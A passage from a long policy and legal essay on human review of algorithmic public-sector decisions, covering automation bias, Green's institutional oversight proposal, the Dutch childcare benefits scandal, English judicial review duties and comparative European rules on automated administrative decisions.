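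The type of duty also matters. An officer who ticks a box marked "evidence read" is reporting on their own attention, while one who must decide before seeing the recommendation has to produce a decision that can be compared with it. An officer who enters "refuse" on all 70 files would match the software on only 40, while a careful officer would match it on about 66 if the software is right 95% of the time. When the recommendation was visible, both could have confirmed everything and left the same log.

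This catches only gross carelessness. An officer who skims each file for obvious signs might agree with the software nearly as often as the careful one does, and overlook the same payslip. Where the law leaves room for discretion, the authority learns even less from agreement. In such cases, the EDPS recommends giving reviewers criteria for a good decision, which guide their judgment without replacing it.

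The first sentence of the specification is probably the best protection against narrowing, because it states a purpose that an officer can use when the listed steps don't cover a case. The hospital letter isn't on any list, but ignoring it would plainly be a poor way to stop wrong decisions. The sentence won't help if the manager counts only completed files. If claims rise to 150 a day, the officer must be able to hand more of them back, and the manager must find another officer or let people wait.

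## Third view: make the authority prove that review works before relying on it

The duty specification for the benefits officer is based on the assumption that an officer who follows it will catch a useful share of the software's mistakes. The authority could write the specification, train its staff and start sending letters without checking this. On the third view, the authority would have to test the assumption before it could use human review to justify adopting the software.

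### What 41 policies expect of a reviewer

The view's main advocate is Ben Green, who counted the oversight policies. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores used in American criminal justice and child protection. He found them through searches, academic articles and news stories, so they are not a random sample.

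Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions. Fourteen others emphasise that a person keeps the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven, the most demanding, require human input to be "meaningful".

Green thinks all three approaches fail. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions do not cover many of the systems that anger the public, because a person already makes the final decision in those. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and in his reading of the research, they tend to overrule good advice and follow bad advice. He does cite one child-protection agency whose staff overrode many mistaken scores. Policies on "meaningful" input generally call for reviewers who can disagree with the system, understand it and consider everything relevant. He argues that the power to disagree often makes decisions worse, explanations do not reliably improve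 understanding, and even trained people rely on the algorithm.

He also argues, without relying on any particular experiment, that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making them. The argument applies more to a judge estimating whether a defendant will reoffend than to the benefits officer, who can often settle a claim by finding a payslip.

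### How review protects the software

Green also claims that ineffective review does harm, because it reassures people about algorithms they would otherwise reject. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), a case about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but let judges consider it as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

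Green finds this circular. If a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge, and if it is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences. He thinks the court should have examined the quality of the score instead of relying on judges to correct it.

He applies the same reasoning to guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign. An authority that distrusts its software enough to want many overrides should improve the software or stop using it.

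Human review also gives an agency someone to blame. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they chose to put the system into use.

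### The nearest person

The term "moral crumple zone" describes this pattern. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) traces it through several accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor had too little. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in one important tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about a troublesome pipe and kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

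Elish doesn't think operators always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was that some patients felt pain. The public also learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to take the blame mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she thinks these perceptions can influence liability.

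The benefits officer is very vulnerable to this kind of blame. The payslip was in the file and the officer's name is in the log, so a journalist who sees only that file will ask why the officer missed the payslip long before asking who set the workload at 120 claims a day.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is automated except for a person who rubber-stamps the results. One of his examples is border police who search travellers picked out by software from passenger records. The officer formally decides on each search, but Wagner thinks that in practice officers follow every lead, partly because the police use the searches to calibrate the system. If a search is wrongful, the officer is personally liable, while no legal framework holds the developers accountable for the error.

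Wagner gives seven signs of quasi-automation. Four cover matters that regulators also ask about: too little time, poor qualifications, missing information, and authority that the person lacks or rarely uses. The other three are that the person carries heavy liability if the task goes wrong, gets little support from the employer, and has to adapt to the system instead of the reverse. He includes liability because an employer that makes a powerless person answer for mistakes may have hired that person to take the blame.

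Wagner and Green disagree about overrides. Wagner thinks someone who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably lacks real power. Green's position is stronger here, because a careful officer also rarely disagrees with software that is usually right.

Wagner argues that people with little control should not carry much liability, and that organisations should lose the legal advantages they gain by adding such people. He points to the "just culture" in EU aviation rules, under which airlines and authorities may not punish front-line staff for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". This protection does not cover gross negligence or wilful violations. By that standard, the benefits authority could not discipline an officer for missing a payslip in a 3.5-minute review, but could discipline one who recorded a telephone call that never took place.

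### What the authority would have to prove

Green calls his alternative "institutional oversight". For decisions above some threshold of seriousness, an agency would have to complete two stages before using the algorithm.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies using an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, given the harm a mistake would cause. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data.

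| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

The benefits office's eligibility rules leave little discretion, so the table supports automating most decisions if software that is right 95% of the time counts as trustworthy. Green adds that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. If 95% is too low for decisions that can make people lose their homes, officers should decide claims themselves unless research shows that the software helps them.

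An agency that still wants to combine the two must then show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then running experiments with the staff who would use the system. The agency may adopt the combination only if the results suggest that it will improve decisions and that staff can do the checking expected of them. The agency must also plan for monitoring after adoption, for instance by looking for racial disparities in overrides.

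Suppose the benefits authority runs a test on 1,000 old claims for which specialists have established the right answers. The software alone gets 50 wrong. Officers who see its recommendations correct 20 of those mistakes but change ten correct recommendations, which leaves 40 wrong. The review has helped, but the authority also needs to know how many claims officers would get wrong without any software. Adopting the software is an improvement if that number is 60, but the authority should not adopt it if the number is only 30.

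At 3.5 minutes each, one officer could review the 1,000 claims in just over eight working days, though the authority should spread them among several officers. A specialist who spends twenty minutes on each claim would need nearly 48 working days to establish the right answers, which is still a small amount of work for a national authority.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and seeks approval from the public or an elected body. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to explain a proposed surveillance technology at an open council meeting and lets the council refuse it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and must respond to them.

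### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration used a risk model for years without any such approval. Its benefits division, Toeslagen, paid parents childcare benefit in advance and could reclaim the money later. From 2011, it focused increasingly on fraud, partly for political reasons. Pressure grew after a gang claimed benefits on a large scale in the names of people it had brought from Bulgaria.

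The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes the model that Toeslagen introduced in 2013. The model learned from past correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and produced a score between 0 and 1. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself.

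The model scored each month's applications, and staff manually checked the 100 with the highest scores. They could telephone the parents, ask them for documents or invite them to an office, and meanwhile Toeslagen could hold back the payment. The staff could not see which indicators had produced the score, and the tax administration confirmed in writing that staff did not know why the system had selected a case.

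They nevertheless had the power to label a parent a fraudster, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. Parents with that label might have to repay tens of thousands of euros. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the tax authorities to reclaim everything. If a parent with the label owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which ruled out repayment in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

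These reviewers would have done well on some of the regulators' criteria, because they acted before a payment went out, could ask for more evidence, and had the authority to decide. But someone who knows only that a computer flagged a file as risky has reason to be suspicious but doesn't know what to look for, so a missing signature could seem to confirm the suspicion.

They also could not have corrected the bias. The Dutch government told Amnesty International that the data protection authority had not found staff stopping anyone's benefit because of nationality. Amnesty replied that this was irrelevant because the model had already made non-Dutch parents more likely to face a check. Even a fair official reviewing the flagged files would have passed on that discrimination without seeing it.

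### Who took the blame

The data protection authority found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and held the finance minister responsible as the person legally in charge of the data. The junior finance minister endorsed its conclusions, as the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) later reminded parliament. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, reports that the authority fined the minister, Wopke Hoekstra, €2.75 million in his capacity as head of the tax administration.

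A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. Judges who had upheld decisions against parents also faced criticism. The head of the data protection authority accused the country's highest administrative court of discrimination, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). Ministers acknowledged institutional racism in May 2022, but DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that a court in The Hague had ruled out criminal proceedings against the tax office. A further official report found that it could happen again unless officials changed how they regard people's constitutional rights, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

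These accounts do not present the staff who checked the files as the main culprits, so the case is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. It resembles the Therac-25 case, because the facts emerged slowly and investigators turned to the institution before the public had decided who was at fault. In the meantime, the parents were blamed. By mid-2021, 42,000 of them had come forward as victims.

Green's procedure might have helped most by forcing the tax administration to describe its system correctly. In July 2017, the administration told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Nearly two years later, the director of Toeslagen conceded that its statements had been wrong or incomplete. If Toeslagen had been required to publish the indicators in 2013, anyone could have read that being Dutch was one of them.

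Publication might not have stopped the model, though. An elected body could well have approved it in the political climate of 2013, since most voters had nothing to fear from an indicator that counted against foreigners. A ban on using nationality would have protected parents better than a vote. Amnesty also calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. The harsh repayment rules and the unanswered letters would have hurt parents however Toeslagen had chosen its files.

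### Proof for software, but not for people

Officials decided benefit claims by hand for decades without anyone first proving that they did it well. If officers get 8% of claims wrong unaided and would get 5% wrong with the software, delaying the software for studies and hearings harms claimants. In an office that handles 120 claims a day, 220 days a year, a year's delay means 792 additional wrong decisions.

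Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still look for other reforms, and that officials who decide alone still work under existing constraints on their discretion. Neither point would help the 792 claimants much. His experiments offer a better answer, because an authority cannot show that software improves its officers' decisions without measuring how they decide unaided. The authority then needs evidence about both, and the default counts against the software only when that evidence is missing. That seems fair, because the software would repeat the same mistake in every office in the country.

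Still, officials can do a great deal of damage without an algorithm. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, Dutch officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. They found these applicants by searching a database, without using the risk model. A law that required proof only for algorithms would not have applied to this search.

Delay is also a bigger problem when software keeps changing. The data protection authority obtained eight versions of the Dutch model's scoring card from the three years to April 2019. Green requires continued monitoring but sets no rule for when a revised model must go back for approval. Eight public hearings in three years would be excessive, but a single approval in 2013 could have covered a model that later used quite different indicators. A workable compromise might be to require new approval when the agency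 adds an indicator or purpose, and only a new test of the reviewers when it retrains the model.

Spatola (2026), a social psychologist, notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that American states including Maryland and Texas are combining human review with inventories of systems and impact assessments. He wants agencies to test whether staff still notice failures after repeated exposure to a system, because he found that people who had come to rely on one missed even obvious errors. This is a problem for Green's laboratory experiments, since an officer in the first week of a trial is probably more alert than the same officer a year later. The benefits authority would need to repeat its test on officers who had grown used to the software.

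Wilson and colleagues build on Green's argument. They advise readers who come across a "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person has and whether any research shows it. They also want researchers to watch reviewers at work and count how often they override the system. Unlike Green, they attach no legal consequence to missing evidence, so an agency that has none can keep relying on human review.

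### What the officer still owes the claimant

An authority could pass its test and win public approval with officers who correct 20 of the software's 50 mistakes. The decision against the woman who lost her flat may be one of the other 30. The authority could truthfully tell her that the arrangement is performing as well as it promised, but this would not help her.

Green wants the argument after a harmful decision to focus on whether the agency should have adopted the algorithm, rather than on whether the official checked properly. He would still hold staff accountable, depending on whether the algorithm was suitable and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to catch its errors. This standard protects an officer who had 3.5 minutes per claim in an office that never tested anything, but it is much less useful for judging an officer who had ten minutes in an office that had tested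 thoroughly and did not open the file.

His proposal contains no duty to read the evidence or to give the claimant reasons, so it needs something like the duty specification from the second view. The authority would test officers who followed that specification, and the results would apply only while officers kept following it. If the woman's officer had read the payslip and misunderstood it, the authority would be accountable for a kind of error it expected from its test results. If the officer had never opened the file, that would have breached a duty owed in her case, and the authority could not defend the refusal by citing results from officers who had read the evidence.

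## Fourth view: apply the duties that administrative law already imposes

On a fourth view, the benefits officer already has a duty to read the evidence that Green's procedure leaves out. An official who exercises a statutory power must find out enough to decide, keep an open mind, consider what matters and, in many cases, explain the result. Courts enforced these duties long before benefits offices used software. On this view, Parliament does not need to define the reviewer's job, because whoever signs the refusal is a decision-maker with these duties.

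The best argument for this view is that the duties apply whether or not a decision counts as solely automated. A reviewer whose involvement is enough to avoid the Article 22C safeguards still has to decide lawfully. If the reviewer breaches these duties, a court can quash the decision, which it would not do merely because an officer had ignored a regulator's guidance. Judges also have long experience of ministers who sign what other people have prepared for them.

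### Finding out enough

The leading English case on inquiry is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, reported in 1977. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State doubted that the council could select pupils in time, considered its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original scheme.

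The House of Lords ruled against the minister. As Huq explains, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the correct question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The correct question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and a selection procedure can be unsatisfactory without making it unreasonable to proceed. The minister also knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

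Both parts of this test fit the benefits officer well. The correct question is whether the claimant qualifies, and an officer who only checks the recommendation for obvious errors is answering a different question. If the claim depends on income, the officer also needs evidence of income, which in the woman's case means opening the payslip.

Courts do not require an authority to make every useful inquiry. In *R (Plantagenet Alliance Ltd) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that what to look into and how far to go are mainly for the authority to decide. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed. The missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational. This applies the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a case reported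 in 1948, under which judges interfere with a decision only if no reasonable authority could have made it.

The woman would probably meet this threshold if she could prove that nobody had opened her payslip. A self-employed claimant might not meet it if the officer had read his bank statements but had not telephoned a customer about an unpaid invoice. The call would have been sensible, but a refusal without it is hardly irrational. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal confirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information. This principle helps a visa applicant more than a benefits claimant, whose entitlement mostly depends on fixed conditions.

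### Finding out about the software

Huq argued in December 2026 that if AI materially influences a decision, the duty of reasonable inquiry should extend to whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily its officials rely on the system.

Suppose that ten of the day's 120 claimants are paid weekly by their employers, and the software misreads the payslips of three of them. It also gets three of the other 110 claims wrong. The overall error rate is still 5%, but it is 30% for the weekly-paid claimants and under 3% for everyone else. An authority that asks the supplier only for the overall rate will not learn this. If Huq is right, the authority may have to ask how well the software handles the kinds of claim it will receive.

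Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, questions whether the *Wednesbury* standard is demanding enough and argues for a stricter duty to inquire where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Alternatively, he suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is sufficient. The more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more central information about the recommendation's reliability becomes, so a decision made without that information may be irrational under the ordinary test.

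This reply is convincing if the authority never asked how often its software is wrong, but less so if it asked and accepted the supplier's answer of "95%" without checking further. To help the weekly-paid claimants, a judge would have to find that no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with that figure, and many reasonable authorities probably would be. Craig's doubt therefore seems justified in the second case, which may well be more common, since most suppliers have such a figure ready.

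Extending the duty to the software also shifts it from the officer to whoever bought the software. An officer can open a payslip but cannot test a system on a thousand old claims while deciding cases. The buyer has to run that test and then tell the officer that weekly payslips need a second look.

### Letting something else decide

An official who has discretion, meaning a lawful choice between outcomes, must use it. Officials "fetter" their discretion if they follow a rule so rigidly that they will not listen to someone whose case is different. They can also breach this duty by letting someone else make the choice. In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court held that he had in effect let the agriculture minister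 decide. A benefits officer who refuses whenever the software recommends refusal is in much the same position.

Lord Sales (2025) said in *AI and Public Law* that an official could lawfully rely on automated advice if the official can show meaningful human oversight. He was a justice of the UK Supreme Court when he gave this lecture to government lawyers. His conditions are nearly the same as those in the EU's 2018 guidance on Article 22. A lawyer who relies on the old law on fettering to avoid defining meaningful human involvement may therefore end up with much the same definition as the guidance.

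The rule against fettering discretion also applies only where the officer has discretion. If the law denies a benefit to everyone with savings above a limit, an officer who applies the limit rigidly is only obeying the law. The rule matters more when the officer has to judge whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline. Sales thinks courts may find automated systems inappropriate where officials need to exercise discretion case by case, and he doubts that AI is currently well suited to judgments such as whether someone is of good character. But he also values consistency, which software can improve. Courts increasingly accept that authorities may apply a policy consistently as long as they allow for unusual cases.

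He also raises the more basic question of whether the authority has the legal power to decide by machine. A statute that lets a minister act through officials does not necessarily let the minister act through software. Sales considers this less of a problem where an active human decision-maker uses AI as an aid. An authority unsure of its powers therefore has another reason to keep an officer in the process, and it may be tempted to avoid checking closely how active the officer is.

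### Weighing what matters

Officials must consider whatever the statute expressly or implicitly requires them to consider, and must ignore what it rules out. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, explain how automation bias could lead an official to breach this duty. An official who follows a prompt and disregards everything else may miss a relevant matter, and one who uses a score for a decision it was not meant to support may be relying on an irrelevant matter. The second error could occur in the benefits office if the software scored claims to select some for a closer look and the officer treated a high score as a reason to refuse.

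The two lawyers also connect automation bias with fettering, where an official follows the prompt without thinking it through, and with the duty to inquire, where the official relies on the prompt and never learns the facts. In each instance, the claimant uses an established ground of challenge, and the bias only explains how the official broke the rule.

Often the explanation is unnecessary, because the refusal itself shows that the official ignored something relevant, such as the woman's payslip. Kazim and Tomlinson contrast this with a claim that depends on showing automation bias across the whole system, for instance by showing that every case a triage tool marks as high-risk ends in an adverse decision. The court would then need detailed data on how officials decide, which the government may not have collected or published. Kazim and Tomlinson expect few officials to admit openly to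 "the computer says no". They also noted in 2023 that courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

Sales lists four matters that courts should check a human decision-maker has considered:

- whether the data that go into the system have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how accurately the system performs in live use
- how important the factors outside the model are
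- how uncertain the causal relationship is between the inputs and the prediction

The benefits officer can deal with the factors outside the model by reading the file. The other three require information that only the authority or its supplier is likely to have. Even a conscientious officer cannot take into account an accuracy figure they have never seen.

### Giving reasons

English law has no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes impose one and courts sometimes imply one out of fairness. In *Doody* (1993), which Sales cites, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who set the minimum term for a life prisoner had to show "how his mind is working". An officer who confirmed a refusal without thinking about it would struggle to do this honestly.

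The duty is usually stronger on the Continent. A 2026 study in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* asked legal experts how the law of eleven jurisdictions (seven EU member states, the EU itself, the UK, the United States and China) would deal with the same hypothetical cases. In one case, Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the local authority refuses her application, saying only that a licence would be against the public interest.

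In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) give the Austrian and Chinese answers, and colleagues cover the other jurisdictions. In Austria, the refusal would be unlawful because the authority must tell Ms Tramp which factors counted against her. The EU contributor similarly concludes that an official could not justify a refusal merely by pointing to the program's opinion.

The experts differ more over whether the authority could repair the refusal by giving reasons in court. German law lets an authority add missing reasons later, but only those it had at the time. The orthodox English approach allows later evidence that clarifies a decision but not evidence that changes its basis. The UK contributor thinks a pragmatic judge might still let the authority explain how the program balanced the factors. A Dutch court could annul the refusal but uphold its legal consequences if the authority gave adequate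 reasons, in which case Ms Tramp would win her case but still have no licence.

Nominal review is difficult to defend under the German rule, because an officer whose only reason was the recommendation cannot later add a reason that the officer did not have at the time. Sales would be somewhat more lenient, because automated systems often cannot give reasons immediately, but he wants courts to scrutinise later explanations carefully, especially where the responsible official cannot explain the system's result. Accepting later reasons has one practical advantage for the woman, because an official who has to write reasons for the court may then read her payslip.

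### The Italian rule against exclusive reliance

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has gone further than the English courts. In three judgments between April 2019 and February 2020, it developed the principle of non-exclusivity. De Bellis explains in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, a chapter of the comparative study, that a person has a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Someone must be able to check, validate or refute the computer's result. The court based the principle on Article 22 of the GDPR, but one Italian scholar she cites thinks it expands the protection considerably, because Article 22 has exceptions.

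Authorities can still use algorithms under this principle. The April 2019 judgment, about software that assigned teachers to schools, allows them even for discretionary decisions, provided the authority meets requirements such as transparency and non-discrimination. The human can also sometimes act after the decision takes effect. De Bellis applies the principle to a mistaken tax penalty and concludes that the taxpayer could ask for an administrative review afterwards. The British regulator's draft guidance would not count such a review as involvement in the decision. On De Bellis's reading, the benefits authority could perhaps let its software refuse claims and have the officer reconsider those that claimants dispute.

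Under Italy's Law 132 of September 2025, AI may only support an official's decision, and the individual "remains solely responsible" for measures that involve it. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, the study's concluding chapter, Ferrari Zumbini calls this extremely important because a natural person must always be responsible. She infers that officials have a duty not to accept a computer's output passively.

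For an official with 3.5 minutes per file, sole responsibility looks more like the moral crumple zone that Elish described. The statute makes the official answerable for the decision but, as Ferrari Zumbini presents it, does not guarantee them any time to review it. To get damages under Italian law, however, a claimant has to prove that the authority itself was negligent in its organisation, according to De Bellis, either through a significant programming error or through a serious failure to check that the system was working. If the authority had tested its software regularly, the claimant might therefore get no compensation, even though the official is responsible for the refusal.

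### How far other countries agree

Ferrari Zumbini concludes that human oversight is now a shared "procedural minimum", although the six countries she describes differ considerably in what they require and how they organise it. People can supervise an algorithm before an authority adopts it, while it runs, or by reviewing its output before the final decision.

| Country | What the law requires |
|---|---|
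| Austria | An authorised person approves and signs written decisions, though tax law treats decisions from the authority's own computers as approved |
| Estonia | Extensive automation, but a person must step in if the software cannot protect values such as privacy or a correct result |
| Germany | Full automation only where the authority has no discretion; officials must consider submissions that the software cannot assess |
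| Italy | AI only supports the decision, and the official must be free to override it |
| Netherlands | No rule that a person must take part, but the authority must be able to reconstruct and justify the result |
| United Kingdom | No rule that a person must take part in every decision, but enough oversight for fairness, for instance through sampling or a human appeal |

This agreement is very general. Ferrari Zumbini herself calls the Austrian signature merely formal, and a British authority could comply by checking a sample that does not include the woman's claim. The study also relies on experts' accounts of the law and their predictions about invented cases, so it shows what lawyers expect of officials and courts but provides little evidence of what officials do.

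Several of these legal systems allow full automation only for decisions that involve no discretion. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, reports this rule in Spanish regions such as Catalonia and Andalusia. A benefits office that followed this approach could let software decide claims with fixed conditions and give its officer twenty minutes to consider a missed deadline or a disputed illness.

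Human control can also make things worse. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan manipulated a Covid tracking system to give high-risk codes to hundreds of people who planned to protest over a financial scandal, so they could not travel. The officials were able and willing to override the algorithm, and people needed protection from them.

### Whose duty it is, and who enforces it

In a judicial review, the woman sues the authority, and the court can quash the refusal without establishing which official should have opened the payslip. The duty to inquire concerns what the authority knew and did. If another official had checked the payslip the day before and recorded the result, the authority might have met that duty even though the officer who signed never looked. The old duties therefore leave much of the accountability gap inside the authority open.

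Supporters of this view can reasonably answer that the authority is the right defendant because it chose the software, set the workload at 120 claims and can afford to put things right. But nobody is required to turn the duties into instructions for officers. A new officer deciding what to do with the next file will get more help from the duty specification in the second view than from a court judgment about grammar schools.

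A reviewer can even make it harder for a claimant to recover damages. De Bellis discusses a hypothetical case in which a discriminatory algorithm flags a man as a potential hooligan and he is then banned from a stadium. In Austria, the man would struggle to prove that the discriminatory alert had caused his loss if a human issued the ban.

This approach assumes that somebody sues. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that people often do not know that AI is affecting them, and that gaps between regulators leave some without redress. British benefits claimants can usually appeal to a tribunal, which decides the claim afresh and so has little need to establish how carefully the officer worked. The invented office refuses 40 claims a day, or 8,800 in a year of 220 working days. If one refused claimant in 5,000 sought judicial review, the office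 would face fewer than two cases a year, too few for its managers to learn much about the other refusals.

Those who do sue face a procedure that suits disputes about law better than disputes about software. Sales points out that judges in judicial review rarely hear witnesses or order the disclosure of documents. They rely on the authority's duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts even when they damage its case. Claimants normally have no more than three months to start proceedings, which is very little time to find out how a system works, particularly if the supplier keeps it secret or nobody fully understands it.

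He suggests several changes that judges could make without new legislation. The duty of candour could begin before the claim begins, and courts could extend the time limit more readily or use test cases for problems that affect many people. He is more cautious about asking judges to assess whether a whole system carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness. The Supreme Court warned in 2021 that courts are poorly equipped for such statistical exercises and could intrude on the government's work.

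Official law reform bodies doubt that the existing law is enough. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) for England and Wales includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector. According to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, the Commission considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising such decisions. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) announces a similar review there, where no overarching law covers the subject. Sales is more hopeful. He thinks judges already have some of the tools they need, but he too would like clearer guidance from Parliament.

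His proposal on the burden of proof could help the woman most. He thinks that where there are signs of a systemic problem, a court could require the authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces in other cases. The benefits authority would then have to account for the three weekly payslips its software misreads every day. But she would first need some sign that other claimants had the same problem, and she has only her own refusal letter.

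## Fifth view: protect the person whether or not a human took part

A fifth view is that a person's protection should depend mainly on how much the decision harmed them and how far software influenced it. The woman who lost her flat knows that the authority refused her claim and what she lost as a result, but she cannot know how carefully the officer read her file or whether anyone ever tested the officers. On this view, the authority should tell her about the software, hear her side and have someone reconsider her claim, however long the first officer spent on her file.

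Much of this view's appeal is practical. A refusal letter and a logged recommendation are easier to find than proof that an officer paid attention to the case. An authority would also gain nothing by adding a nominal reviewer, because it would owe claimants the same safeguards either way.

### Replacing a ban or widening protection

The UK government wanted to replace a restriction on automation with safeguards. According to *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, the government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles while keeping robust protection against unfairness. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change does not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

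Others want protection to reach more decisions. Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, a commentary on the bill that became the 2025 Act, criticises it for requiring human involvement only where a decision uses sensitive data. A decision can help or harm someone regardless of the data it uses. The commentary is about full automation, but the same reasoning covers assisted decisions, since losing a flat does the same harm when an officer has clicked "confirm". The ideas for protecting people in assisted decisions come separately from a legal scholar, a court and two data protection authorities, and none amounts to a complete statute.

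### The four safeguards and where they stop

If software alone had refused the woman's claim, Article 22C of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* would require the authority to tell her so. She could then ask for an officer, dispute the refusal and make representations, for instance by sending her payslip with an explanation.

The article does not specify how much the authority must tell her. A letter saying "software refused your claim" is information about the decision, but it would help her far less than one explaining that the software had misread her weekly payslip and put her income above the limit. EU law is clearer on this. In early 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

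Article 22C also sets no deadline and does not suspend the refusal in the meantime. The Secretary of State could fill some of these gaps, because Article 22D allows regulations on how and when an authority must provide each safeguard, and on which measures do not count. For instance, a minister could require a reply within two weeks, or rule that a web form nobody reads does not count.

None of the four safeguards applies if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, and regulators have difficulty proving whether one was. Suppose an officer reads one claimant's file for three minutes, misunderstands it and refuses the claim, while software alone wrongly refuses another claimant. Both lose the same benefit, but only the second has rights under Article 22C.

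A defender of the threshold could answer that a person has already considered the first claimant's case. That is a fair reason not to promise her further human intervention, but it doesn't justify withholding the other three safeguards, since the officer never heard from her and she may not know that software was involved. British benefits claimants can usually appeal to a tribunal, so the lack of these safeguards probably matters more for decisions without an appeal, such as choosing whom to investigate.

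### Butler on the last word

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Oliver Butler (2025) explains how English administrative law also came to put so much weight on the person at the end of the process. He uses "augmented decision-making" for systems in which an algorithm produces a recommendation or first classification and a human reviews it and acts on it. He studies these together with fully automated systems because people make important choices in both, including which data to train the model on and where to use it.

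He discusses the rule against delegation, which bars an official from handing a power to somebody else without authority. Courts mostly apply it to the final decision. In *New College London*, the Supreme Court considered the confirmations that colleges issue to students they have accepted. A confirmation was strong evidence in a student's favour, but the court found no unlawful delegation to the colleges because immigration officials kept "the last word" and refused a significant number of confirmed students.

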